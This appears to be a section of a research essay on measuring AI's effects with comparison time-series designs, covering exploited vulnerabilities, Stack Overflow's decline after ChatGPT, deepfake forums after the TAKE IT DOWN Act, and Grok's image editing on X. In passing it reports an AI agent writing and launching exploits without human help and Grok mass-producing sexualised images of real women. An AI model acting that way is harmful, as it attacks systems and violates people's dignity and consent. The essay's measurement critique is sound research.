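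Later counts of exploited flaws rose more clearly than VulnCheck's half-year figures. Cyber Daily's *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found a year-on-year increase of up to 40% in newly exploited flaws. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, according to Greig, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore about two-thirds higher. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) lists 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025.

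VulnCheck's own list had reached 1,363 for 2026 by mid-November, compared with 495 at the end of June. Cornelißen reports that the exploited share was still steady at about 1.4%. Since the number of CVEs was growing rapidly, a steady share means that exploitation grew just as rapidly, whereas in the first half of the year it had grown much more slowly than the number of CVEs.

The figure of 1,363 may not reflect a surge in attacks. Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's list with three others, counted 674 new entries in the first eight months. If VulnCheck was counting the same kind of entry, it must have added about 690 in the next two and a half months, more than three times the earlier monthly rate. Attacks may have increased that fast, or VulnCheck may have added a batch of older cases or counted entries differently. Each entry's listing date and earliest evidence of exploitation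 would help distinguish these explanations.

The lists all show that attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, and the rise is too widespread to come from how one company keeps its records. It's much less clear how much of the rise came from AI, because attackers also had twice as many new CVEs to choose from and defenders may have watched for attacks more closely. Google's analysts attribute the rise mainly to quick attacks on flaws that companies had already disclosed, and consider it possible that attackers used language models to study the patches.

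There is direct evidence that some attackers use AI in this way. In May, Google described a criminal group that had planned a large attack using an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) apparently developed with AI. Google believes it may have prevented the attack. In November, its analysts reported an AI system that wrote and launched exploits for already patched flaws without human help (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). But two cases can't show how many of the year's exploited flaws involved AI, or whether Mythos Preview's announcement made any difference.

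### Better series for discovery and misuse

To measure discovery, an analyst could follow a fixed group of assigners and date each flaw from its first report to the software's maintainers. Projects whose maintainers had early access to Mythos Preview could be the exposed group, with similar projects that lacked access as the comparison series. However, Anthropic and its partners chose important software, which other researchers were probably also examining more closely than the comparison projects. The comparison would also stop being useful once everyone could use a similar model.

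A measure of misuse should give each month's CVEs the same amount of time to be exploited. An analyst could count how many had evidence of exploitation within 90 days of publication, and wait until 90 days after a month ends before adding it to the series. The count should use the same monitoring systems throughout.

Old flaws would be even more informative. An analyst could count how many CVEs published before 2025 are first exploited in each month of 2026. The surge in new CVEs can't enlarge this group, so it couldn't explain a rise in the count after similar models became generally available. Attackers with a better model, however, could write exploits for flaws that had previously been too much trouble. The count would normally fall as the flaws aged and companies replaced the affected software, so the analyst would need to compare it with the count for older CVEs at the same age.

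## Stack Overflow after ChatGPT, measured against comparison sites

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the number of posts there fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000. A decline in programming questions is not a harm like fraud, but researchers have compared this decline with other websites and with earlier years. The misuse series so far have no such comparison, but an analyst could build one in the same way.

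### Four sites where ChatGPT was less useful

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites to estimate how much of the fall came from ChatGPT. Two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school maths exams at the time, so it was a poor substitute for either site. The other two are programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

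The researchers counted questions and answers each week from January 2022 to May 2023 and fitted a difference-in-differences model:

log(Posts_pt) = α_p + λ_t + β·Treated_pt + e_pt

This is the two-way fixed effects regression again, with a term for each site (α_p) and each week (λ_t). Treated_pt is 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of the release and 0 otherwise. Since every site has data for every week, β is the change in Stack Overflow's average log count minus the average change at the other four sites, which count equally regardless of size.

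The estimate of β was −0.163, a fall of 15% averaged over the six months. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 24%. Questions alone fell by 10%, which was not significant at the 5% level.

A second version of the model estimates a separate gap for every week, with the week before the release set to zero. The gap began to widen steadily about eight weeks after the release and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. This delay fits gradual adoption much better than the immediate jumps in cybercrime reports do. The weekly gaps also show whether Stack Overflow was already falling behind the other sites before the release, in which case they would have started above zero and shrunk. The researchers judged that the five sites had moved similarly before the release.

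The 95% interval is probably too narrow, because the model allows for errors that persist within a month but not for those that carry over into the next. There is also only one exposed site. One check is to treat each comparison site as if it were the exposed one and see whether its change is as large. But with five sites in total, Stack Overflow would show the largest fall one time in five by chance, so this test cannot give a p-value below 0.2.

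### Problems with the comparison sites

Russia invaded Ukraine about eight weeks into the series. If the war cut posting on the Russian site by 30% for the rest of 2022 and the site then recovered, the recovery alone would make posting on Stack Overflow appear to fall by about 7%, half the estimated fall. If the slump lasted, it would hide about 1.5 percentage points of a real fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that their results hold without the Russian and Chinese sites, so the war is unlikely to explain the estimate.

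Many Russian and Chinese programmers could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. If they did, ChatGPT would have reduced posting on the comparison sites too, and the estimate would be too small, so the researchers call the 25% a lower bound. This reasoning accounts only for VPN use, and other errors can make the estimate too large.

The university calendar can also bias the comparison, because the period before the release includes a whole summer and the period after it includes almost none. If posting on the maths sites is 20% lower from June to August, comparing Stack Overflow with those two sites alone would show a false fall of about 6%. The weekly terms don't remove this bias, because they capture only seasonal changes that all the sites share.

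Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. Its weekly total had dropped by about 7,000 a year since 2016, and at that rate it would have lost about 8% between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one. The researchers therefore gave each site its own trend and got similar results. Their preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), did the same with data starting in January 2019 and estimated a fall of 16%. So a steady decline doesn't explain the result, but a decline that was already speeding up could.

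On these figures, a plain interrupted time series would have been roughly right. Extending the old decline by six months gives about 56,500 posts a week, and 40,000 is 29% below that. The published article describes the drop as more than five years of the old decline in half a year, but weekly posts had been falling by 7,000 a year, so a drop of 20,000 equals about three years of decline.

Another comparison is between programming languages. Posting fell more for languages that appear in more GitHub projects, and ChatGPT had presumably seen more examples of those languages. The correlation across 69 languages was −0.45. Part of it may come from the units, because the researchers measured each fall in standard deviations, and post counts for popular languages are usually steadier. A 10% fall is two standard deviations for a language whose count normally varies by 5%, but only half of one for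 a language whose count varies by 20%. A separate comparison of more and less popular languages gave the same result, which makes the choice of units less of a concern.

The evidence from individual programmers is weaker. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT were only 2.7% less likely to contribute every week than similar people who didn't. Even if everyone had adopted ChatGPT, a difference of that size could not produce a 25% fall. The researchers reply that people who had left the site were unlikely to see its survey. This is true, but it means the survey gives the main estimate little support.

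### A ban five days later

Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, so a weekly series can't separate the effects of the two. *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum, and reports that people posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow after the ban. It attributes this drop to the ban, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute a drop over the same months to ChatGPT. Neither design can show how much of the drop each caused.

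The ban could directly remove only the answers that AI had written. Burtch, Lee and Chen, in *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, ran a detector on answers from those weeks. It flagged 1% to 2% of them before the release and 3.5% soon after. The share dropped on the day of the ban, then appeared to recover. If the detector caught only a third of AI-written answers, they made up about 6% of all answers, and removing them all would still leave most of the 25% fall unexplained. This calculation excludes any answers lost because the ban put people off contributing, which it may also have done.

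Later deletions don't seem to matter much either. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) compares two copies of the answers on Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. Among answers posted after the release on sites with a lot of code, the deleted ones used wording typical of language models nearly twice as often as those that stayed. But only 4,663 answers had disappeared, too few to change the paper's estimates.

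### The same months a year earlier

An analyst who doubts that other websites are a good comparison can compare the site with its own past instead. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compares the number of questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the number on the same topics in the same months a year earlier. For example, if questions fell by 5% between autumn and winter in the first year and by 20% in the second, the relative fall is about 16%. Seasonal patterns cancel out, and so does a steady decline, because it lowers the winter count by the same percentage in both years.

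Comparing winters does not cancel out an event that affects only one of them. The invasion of Ukraine came in the last three weeks of the comparison winter and could hide part of a real fall. Many technology companies laid off programmers in the winter of ChatGPT's release, which could make the fall look larger.

Burtch and colleagues found a marked fall in questions on Stack Overflow, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put at roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Burtch and colleagues also compared visits to the site with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other popular websites, and estimated that it had lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%. Reddit's programming forums showed no decline in the year-earlier comparison, and they think social ties kept people there. The Reddit result also makes the layoffs a less likely explanation, because programmers who had lost their jobs would presumably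 have posted less on both sites.

The studies disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions became older on average, and concluded that newer users had left. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' comparison, posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, while posts by people with one to 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%. Burtch and colleagues looked only at questions in this analysis, which may partly explain the difference.

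*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years after it. Among the answerers that *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) followed, 4,506 stopped answering after the release and 611 started, while the 2,802 who continued wrote about as many answers as before. Some people leave in any year, so the same count around an earlier date would show how unusual this was.

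### A country that lost access for a month

Italy's data-protection regulator prompted OpenAI to block ChatGPT there from the end of March 2023 until late April. Programmers did not choose these dates, and the start and end of the block each provide a test. If ChatGPT had been replacing Stack Overflow, Italian programmers should have posted more in April and less again in May. Any other explanation would have to account for the timing of both changes.

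*Unraveling the Impact* uses Italy's block on ChatGPT to check its findings about Stack Overflow's ban. Stack Overflow's rule stopped people from posting ChatGPT's answers but still let them consult it, while the block took the tool away. The block was imperfect, as research cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues shows a spike in the use of VPNs and Tor, which hide a user's location. It also lasted only four weeks, which is too short to detect anything but a large effect.

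### Earlier trends on Reddit

*Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) fitted an interrupted time series to monthly posts from August 2021 to July 2024 on the Reddit forum for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Requests for help with specific questions were already falling by about 1.7% a month before ChatGPT, and they did not depart significantly from that trend afterwards. Someone who compared only the averages before and after the release could have mistaken the existing decline for an effect of ChatGPT.

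Requests for advice on strategy had been falling by 0.9% a month before the release and then rose by about 3.5% a month, which put them some 65% above the projected trend after a year. But the SAT was also moving from paper to computer, in March 2023 outside the United States and a year later inside it, and a new format gives students plenty of reasons to ask about strategy. The data also cover only 16 months before the release, so just four calendar months appear twice in that period, and the regression can barely separate the trend from seasonal variation.

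Koonchanok had no comparison group because ChatGPT reached everyone at once. A forum for the ACT, a rival exam, could still help show whether the new SAT format caused the change, because its members had the same access to ChatGPT but were not facing a new SAT. If requests for strategy advice rose equally there, the new format would be a much less likely cause.

In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) chose 90 comparison forums about hobbies such as knitting, where people mostly share projects. They compared posting from December 2022 to May 2023 with the same months a year earlier, then repeated the whole analysis at 66 placebo dates from before the release.

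| Reddit forums | Change at ChatGPT's release, relative to hobby forums | Average change at 66 earlier dates |
|---|---|---|
| 26 giving practical advice | +5% | 0% |
| 29 giving emotional support | −2% | +11% |
| 6 for idle curiosity | −18% | −18% |

The curiosity forums had already been declining by about 18% a year relative to the hobby forums for at least five years before ChatGPT. Their fall after its release has a p-value of 0.002, but this isn't clear evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall, because the p-value accounts for chance and not for the difference in trend.

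Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that every estimate matches its earlier trend. The support forums fit that conclusion less well, since they had been gaining 11% a year and then lost 2%. But the forums' results at false dates ranged from −17% to +27%, so the change could easily be a continuation of the same drift.

Ibrahim and Zaki say they can rule out any fall larger than 3.4% on the advice forums. Their limit relies on a standard error of 0.043, but the estimates at false dates had a standard deviation of 0.062. With the larger figure, the data rule out only falls of more than about 7%. That limit is still far below the 25% fall on Stack Overflow, but the two results need not conflict, because the sites attract different questions.

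People could also have left without lowering the total if AI-written posts had replaced theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki used a detector to estimate that the AI-written share of posts had grown by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums. They calculated that a difference of about 5 points would have been needed to hide a fall of 8%.

It would be easy to rerun the Stack Overflow model with false release dates, since the data go back years. If activity on Stack Overflow often fell 10% or 15% relative to the same four sites before 2022, the published estimate would be much weaker evidence of an effect from ChatGPT.

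### Checks against randomised trials

Kontopantelis and colleagues ranked the interrupted time series just below the randomised trial. Researchers can test that ranking by taking a trial, ignoring its control group and seeing whether a time series gives the same result. Baicker and Svoronos did so in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (2019), using Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in its public health insurance programme for low-income people. Without the lottery's losers as a control group, the time series gave large, statistically significant effects with the wrong sign.

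Series with a comparison group have done better. St. Clair, Cook and Hallberg replaced the control group of a randomised education experiment with other schools, observed at six points before the programme began. *Examining the Internal Validity and Statistical Precision* reports estimates extremely close to those of the experiment, whether or not the researchers first matched the schools on their characteristics. Adding earlier observations helped only if they had modelled the difference in trends correctly, and otherwise could increase the bias. Their follow-up, *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, repeats the exercise with three more datasets and reports no bias where the groups' trends differed in a clear and simple way.

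These few tests all come from schools and health insurance, so they don't provide an error rate for a series of fraud reports. They show that a statistically significant result from a single series may be in the wrong direction, and that adding a comparison series fixes this only if its trend is easy to model.

In *Challenges to validity in single-group interrupted time series analysis*, Linden had no trial to check against, but shows how a comparison can overturn or strengthen a finding from a single series. In July 2000, Florida stopped requiring most adult motorcyclists to wear helmets. Motorcyclist deaths there had been falling since 1975, then jumped immediately and kept rising. Linden found the same pattern in states that had kept their helmet laws, including Nevada and North Carolina. Motorcycle registrations had risen sharply across the country from 2000, so more riders were at risk.

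Linden's comparison shows that much of Florida's rise had a national cause, but the repeal may have added to it. He therefore goes too far in calling the comparison a complete rebuttal of the claim that the repeal caused the rise. He rescaled each state's series by its own average and spread. If he calculated these using the years after 2000 as well, a state where deaths rose by 80% could look the same as one where they rose by 40%.

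In Linden's other example, California raised its cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet and paid for anti-smoking campaigns from 1989. Sales fell, but they had been falling almost as fast since 1983, so California's series alone showed little sign of an effect. Sales in Colorado, Idaho and Montana had followed California's closely until 1989 and then fell much less, and this comparison makes an effect far more believable.

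A single series can be convincing when the change is abrupt and then reverses. *False Dichotomies and Health Policy Research Designs* describes what happened when New Hampshire stopped paying for more than three prescriptions for each poor patient with chronic illnesses. The number of prescriptions halved immediately. About a year later, the state replaced the limit with a one-dollar charge per prescription, and the number climbed back to nearly its old level. Few other causes would begin and end on those dates. Model releases rarely offer such a test, because companies seldom withdraw a model.

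### Finding a comparison for misuse

Countries without access to a model are the most obvious comparison, although offenders can hide their location or target victims abroad. Italy's block on ChatGPT, for example, would not have stopped someone in another country from writing scam emails in Italian. Most crime statistics record where the victim lives, so the analyst would need separate data on offenders' locations. If a release raised fraud by 30% among gangs with access and by 10% among those supposedly without it, the comparison would show a relative rise of only 18%.

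Such a comparison also works only until AI models begin to affect the comparison sites. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their analysis in May 2023, partly because good models were becoming available in Russia and China and partly because models were getting better at mathematics. The six months after ChatGPT's release were enough to detect a change on Stack Overflow, but misuse may take longer to build up.

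An analyst could avoid the problem of location by comparing English phishing with phishing in a language the model still writes clumsily, since a scam email has to be in a language its victim can read. However, even clumsy writing may be much better than what foreign gangs could produce before, while gangs that target English speakers may already have had fluent writers. The release could then affect the comparison language more than English. Gangs can also use the model to write in English and translate the result with separate software. Small languages also produce few reports, and with 20 a month, chance alone typically moves the count by four or five.

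Crimes that AI can't help with are easier to find in existing statistics. Police could compare romance scams with the copying of bank cards at cash machines. If victims report both through the same website, a redesign of the site should affect both counts. The comparison would fail if the two crimes were already following different trends, like the curiosity and hobby forums on Reddit, so the analyst should first repeat it at many earlier dates. It would also fail if the release led offenders to switch from one crime to the other. If romance scams rose by 10% and card copying fell by 5% because gangs had switched, the estimated increase in romance scams would be 16%.

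Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used exam scores to show that ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. For misuse, someone would have to measure, before the release, how much the model helps with each type of crime. The analyst could then rank crimes by that measure, much as the Stack Overflow researchers ranked programming languages, and test whether reports rose most where the model helped most. This test wouldn't require a crime that the model left entirely unaffected, but the ranking would have to be unrelated to other reasons for growth. Online crimes would probably rank near the top, though, and many of them were growing before any chatbot existed.

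## Deepfake forums after a law and a site closure

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied whether a new law and the closure of a large website reduced posting about sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people who never agreed to them. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three sites where people share or request deepfakes, and used other sections of the same sites as a comparison series.

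On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 (Senate Commerce Committee, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*). The Act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. A week later MrDeepfakes, the biggest site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The site's operators blamed lost data and a "critical service provider" that had dropped the site (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). 404 Media could not establish which provider that was or why the site had closed (*Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*). Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore treat the vote and the closure as a single event.

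Only part of the Act applied during the study. The criminal ban took effect when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Websites had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing images, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), so the study can't show whether that process works.

### Building a synthetic control

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unexposed series that tracks the exposed series before the event. Here the exposed series is the number of posts in a site's deepfake section. The unexposed series, which statisticians call donors, are the same site's sections for other pornography. The analyst calculates

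synthetic_t = w1·D1_t + w2·D2_t + … + wJ·DJ_t

gap_t = Y_t − synthetic_t

Y_t is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, and D1_t to DJ_t are the same counts for the J donor sections. The weights, w1 to wJ, can't be negative and must add up to 1. Software finds the weights that minimize the gap before the event and keeps them fixed afterward.

Suppose a deepfake section had 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before a law. One donor had 80, 90 and 100, and another had 140, 150 and 160. A mix of two-thirds of the first donor and one-third of the second matches the deepfake section in all three weeks. If the donors have 110 and 170 posts in the week after the law, the same mix gives a synthetic control of 130. If the deepfake section has 180 posts that week, the estimated effect is 50 extra posts.

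To judge whether a gap is unusual, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran a placebo test on the donors. They divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it, so a high ratio means that the gap between the section and its synthetic control grew after the event. They then treated each donor in turn as the exposed section, built a synthetic control for it and calculated the same ratio. The p-value is the exposed section's rank divided by the number of sections compared.

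On 4chan, an anonymous forum, only ten sections were left after the researchers excluded those with too little data or a poor fit. The request board can rank no higher than first out of ten, however large the effect, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. The Stack Overflow comparison, with five sites, has the same kind of limit. A p-value below 0.05 needs at least 21 sections. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) points out that the common practice of dropping badly fitting donors makes this problem worse.

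### More posts on all three sites

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro withhold the names of two of the sites to avoid sending them visitors. They count a contributor who posts after a two-month gap as newly active.

| Section | Weekly count | Average gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
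| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The researchers call the 4chan result significant because its p-value is the lowest possible for that site. By that rule, ranking first among three boards would also be significant, with a p-value of 0.33. The 4chan result alone is suggestive at best. But five of the seven series ranked first, which is very unlikely to be chance, even though posts and contributors in the same section tend to rise together.

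Over the 23 weeks after the vote, the extra posts add up to more than a fifth of all posts made in Website A's deepfake section during the study, about 15% of those on 4chan's request board, and 5% of those in Website B's "AI-generated" section.

The 3,294 extra posts a week on 4chan include replies as well as requests, because the board has nearly 12 posts per thread. If threads stayed the same length, the increase amounts to about 280 threads a week. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. At that rate, about 240 of the extra threads would be requests for deepfakes.

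A request does not always produce an image. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied a different 4chan board from June to November 2025 and found replies with media or resources to only 62 of 17,702 requests for images. Their software labelled the posts and probably missed some replies, but the board evidently had far more demand than supply.

Website B's "AI-generated" tag describes how someone made an image, and the person in it may not exist. Some of the 103 extra posts may therefore not be deepfakes. The site had also introduced the tag only recently, so the count could have risen because more users learned to apply it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may have avoided the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags after the law passed. If users tagged 65 posts a week "AI-generated" instead of "Celebrities", that would explain nearly two-thirds of the rise.

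The Act may also have affected the donor sections, because it covers real intimate images shared without consent, and sections for other pornography can contain those. If the Act discouraged people from posting them, the synthetic control would fall and the deepfake section would appear to rise relative to it.

### Website A rose too early

Posting on Website A began to rise above its synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote, and the gap was clear by mid-April. The rise began before both the vote and the closure, so neither can have caused it.

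The Senate had passed the bill in February, so some users may have anticipated the law and shared images while it was still legal to do so, or left sites that they expected to close. Britain's Online Safety Act is another possible explanation. It required websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by 16 March 2025, and the regulator, Ofcom, had announced on 3 March that it would check. All three sites had to comply, but users may have reacted differently on each.

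Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with 16 March as the event date. The average gap in posts barely changed, from 737 to 763 a week, while the ratio rose from 79 to 635. The ratio rose partly because weeks when the series were already diverging now count as "after" instead of "before". The researchers conclude that the rise is robust but that they can't attribute its start to either law. That conclusion is fair, but the test also weakens the case that the vote caused the rise, because a break in mid-March fits the data at least as well.

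Posting in the section may also have been speeding up for reasons unrelated to any law. At least 72% of all its posts date from the study period, so it was growing very fast, unless users had deleted many older posts. It had been below its synthetic control in November and December, and a section that starts below its synthetic control and ends above it may just be growing faster than the donors.

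The ratio helps to distinguish these possibilities. With 25 weeks before the event and 23 after, a section that gained on its synthetic control by the same number of posts every week would have a ratio of about 12, whatever that number was. Website A's ratio of 79 is too high for that. But if the donors matched the section's average level and slope and missed a steady acceleration, the ratio would be close to 200 without any event. This is again the problem of fitting a straight line to a curve. The placebo test on donors doesn't solve it, because the test shows only that the deepfake section diverged more than any other section, which would also be true if AI images were spreading faster than other pornography.

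A better check would be to use placebo dates, as Ibrahim and Zaki did for Reddit. Website A's older posts should provide dozens of them.

### 4chan had just come back online

4chan went offline on 14 April after a hack and returned on 25 April, three days before the vote. The outage hit every board, so comparing the request board with the donor boards accounts for the lost posts but not for differences in how quickly boards recovered. The request board was below its synthetic control before the hack and rose above it after 28 April, but weekly data can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the reopening.

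People who had waited nearly two weeks to ask for an image might have posted a burst of requests, but that burst would be unlikely to last until September. Weaker moderation could have a longer effect, though nobody appears to have tested this. According to Information Age's *4chan bounces back from hack*, the attackers reportedly used moderators' personal data to harass them. If some moderators then quit, and they had been removing more posts from the request board than from other boards, the request board's post count would rise without any change in demand.

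### Did MrDeepfakes' users move?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the increases mainly as displacement, meaning that people went elsewhere when one site closed. Many members of Reddit's main deepfake forum had similarly moved to MrDeepfakes itself when Reddit banned the forum in February 2018, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

Displacement is a poor explanation for most of the rise, however. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes over about seven years, or about 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. It also had about 2,560 extra newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes by that count. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier in its last year than on average, and some Website A contributors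 may have been counted twice because they stopped and came back. People who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes might have started to post. But former posters on MrDeepfakes can't account for the whole increase unless they became far more active after they moved.

The timing of posts on Website B also fits poorly with the idea that uploaders moved there after their site closed on 5 May. Posts in its "AI-generated" section dipped slightly until mid-June, then rose sharply for a month. Displaced uploaders had little reason to wait six weeks, although the number of newly active contributors did seem to rise immediately after the closure.

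### New models in the same months

Here, the effect of a model release could be mistaken for the effect of the law and the site closure, which is the reverse of the problem in the earlier cases. If a new model made deepfakes easier to produce in spring 2025, posts in the deepfake sections would have risen, while sections without AI content would have stayed the same. The synthetic control would not show this increase, so the analyst would attribute it to the law and the closure.

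Suitable models did come out at the right time. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found that a few open-weight video models, which anyone can download and modify, accounted for most AI-made sexual video in the online communities they searched. On Civitai, a site for sharing AI models and their output, Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they could attribute to such models. Wan-Video's *Wan2.1 I2V 14B 720P* (2025) dates the release of Wan2.1 to 25 February 2025, about three weeks before Website A's posts began to diverge. Wan-Video's *Wan2.1 VACE 1.3B* (2025) lists further releases on 17 April and 14 May, one before and one after the House vote.

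Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro discuss the two laws, the closure, the outage and changes in tagging, but not model releases. They acknowledge only in general terms that other confounders may remain. The omission matters because the law may have worked better than their estimate suggests. If the law and the closure cut posting on Website A by 300 a week while new models added 1,037, the net effect would still be an increase of 737 a week.

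This explanation is untested. As with flagged images on X, someone who looks for a release near a surge will usually find one. Kamachee and colleagues searched in autumn 2025, so their figures don't show how many people were using Wan2.1 in March. On the Reddit sexual-content forums they searched, the older Stable Video Diffusion had slightly more hits than Wan, 46% against 40%. They counted sexual content in general rather than non-consensual images, because searching for those would have been unethical and possibly illegal.

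Website B offers some indirect support. If MrDeepfakes' users had moved there with their celebrity deepfakes, posts tagged "Fakes" and "Celebrities" should have increased too. Only the "AI-generated" section clearly grew, which is consistent with better models, but a change in tagging would produce the same pattern.

A better comparison for measuring the law's effect would be AI-made pornography of invented people. New models would affect it much as they affect deepfakes, but the Act covers only identifiable people. If both rose equally after April 2025, new models would be the more likely cause. If deepfakes rose less, the law may have deterred some people or led them to switch to invented faces.

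That May, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people, and users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another site. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan posts mentioning models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, and suggest that the ban had driven people to 4chan. Their data begin on 9 June, so they can't compare the rise with the level of posting before the ban.

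### Measuring a release on the same forums

An analyst could estimate a model's effect on the same sites by moving the interruption date to the model's release. For Wan2.1, the existing data include about 16 weeks before the release and nearly nine between the release and the House vote. The British deadline falls within those nine weeks, so the analyst would want a forum that British law doesn't apply to, or a model released in a month without other such events. Since Wan makes video, video posts should rise more than still-image posts if the release had an effect, whereas neither law gives people a reason to switch to video.

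An analyst could also estimate the adoption curve from posts. Medeiros and colleagues found about 10,000 mentions of image and video models among 282,154 posts on 4chan, so an analyst could measure the weekly share that name a new model. On Websites A and B, contributors have usernames, so the analyst could date each person's first mention of the model. Some will have used the model for weeks before mentioning it, and others will never name it.

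The effect may take months to appear, because people have to learn how to use these models. Of 172 named 4chan users who posted their own images, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually as participants in discussions. Forty of those 71 had exchanged posts with someone who gave instructions or shared tools before they posted their own images. Medeiros and colleagues take this as a sign that such helpers turn members into creators, but they don't report how many members had the same contact and never made an image.

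Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator released in November 2022, could serve as a placebo because Stability AI removed adult images from its training data. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 sexual variants of the 2.x models, compared with 37,075 of the 1.x models and 19,015 of SDXL, which followed in July 2023. If deepfake posts rose as much after version 2.0 as after SDXL, the method would be picking up a trend or publicity rather than the effect of what the models could do. But people were probably still learning to use version 1.0, released only three months before 2.0, so a rise in late 2022 could also be a delayed effect of version 1.0.

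## Grok's image editing on X, switched on and then restricted

Grok's image editing on X is a much cleaner case than the deepfake forums, where a law, a site closure and several new models arrived within a few months, and users could have made their images with any tool. On X, a user tags Grok's account under a picture and asks for a change, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that this combines making and publishing an image into a single step. An analyst can count the output day by day and knows which tool made it. X also restricted the feature within weeks, so the analyst can compare the effect of removing access with the effect of granting it.

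### The dates

xAI, the company behind Grok, launched one-click image editing on X in late December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. On 31 December Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a rocket with a woman's body. By 9 January, Grok was telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These applied to paying users too, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

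The start is not clear-cut. The Quint searched X and found that Grok had already fulfilled a request of this kind on 17 December. Indicator, a publication about online deception, cites a CNN report that the surge followed a meeting where Musk complained about the limits on Grok's image and video generation. If xAI then loosened its safeguards without announcing it, the most important date may be unknown outside the company.

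### How many images

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted Grok's images for the *New York Times* in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They found 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and over 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. These totals include all images, so to estimate how many were sexualised, they took 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual. They also checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which comes to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million.

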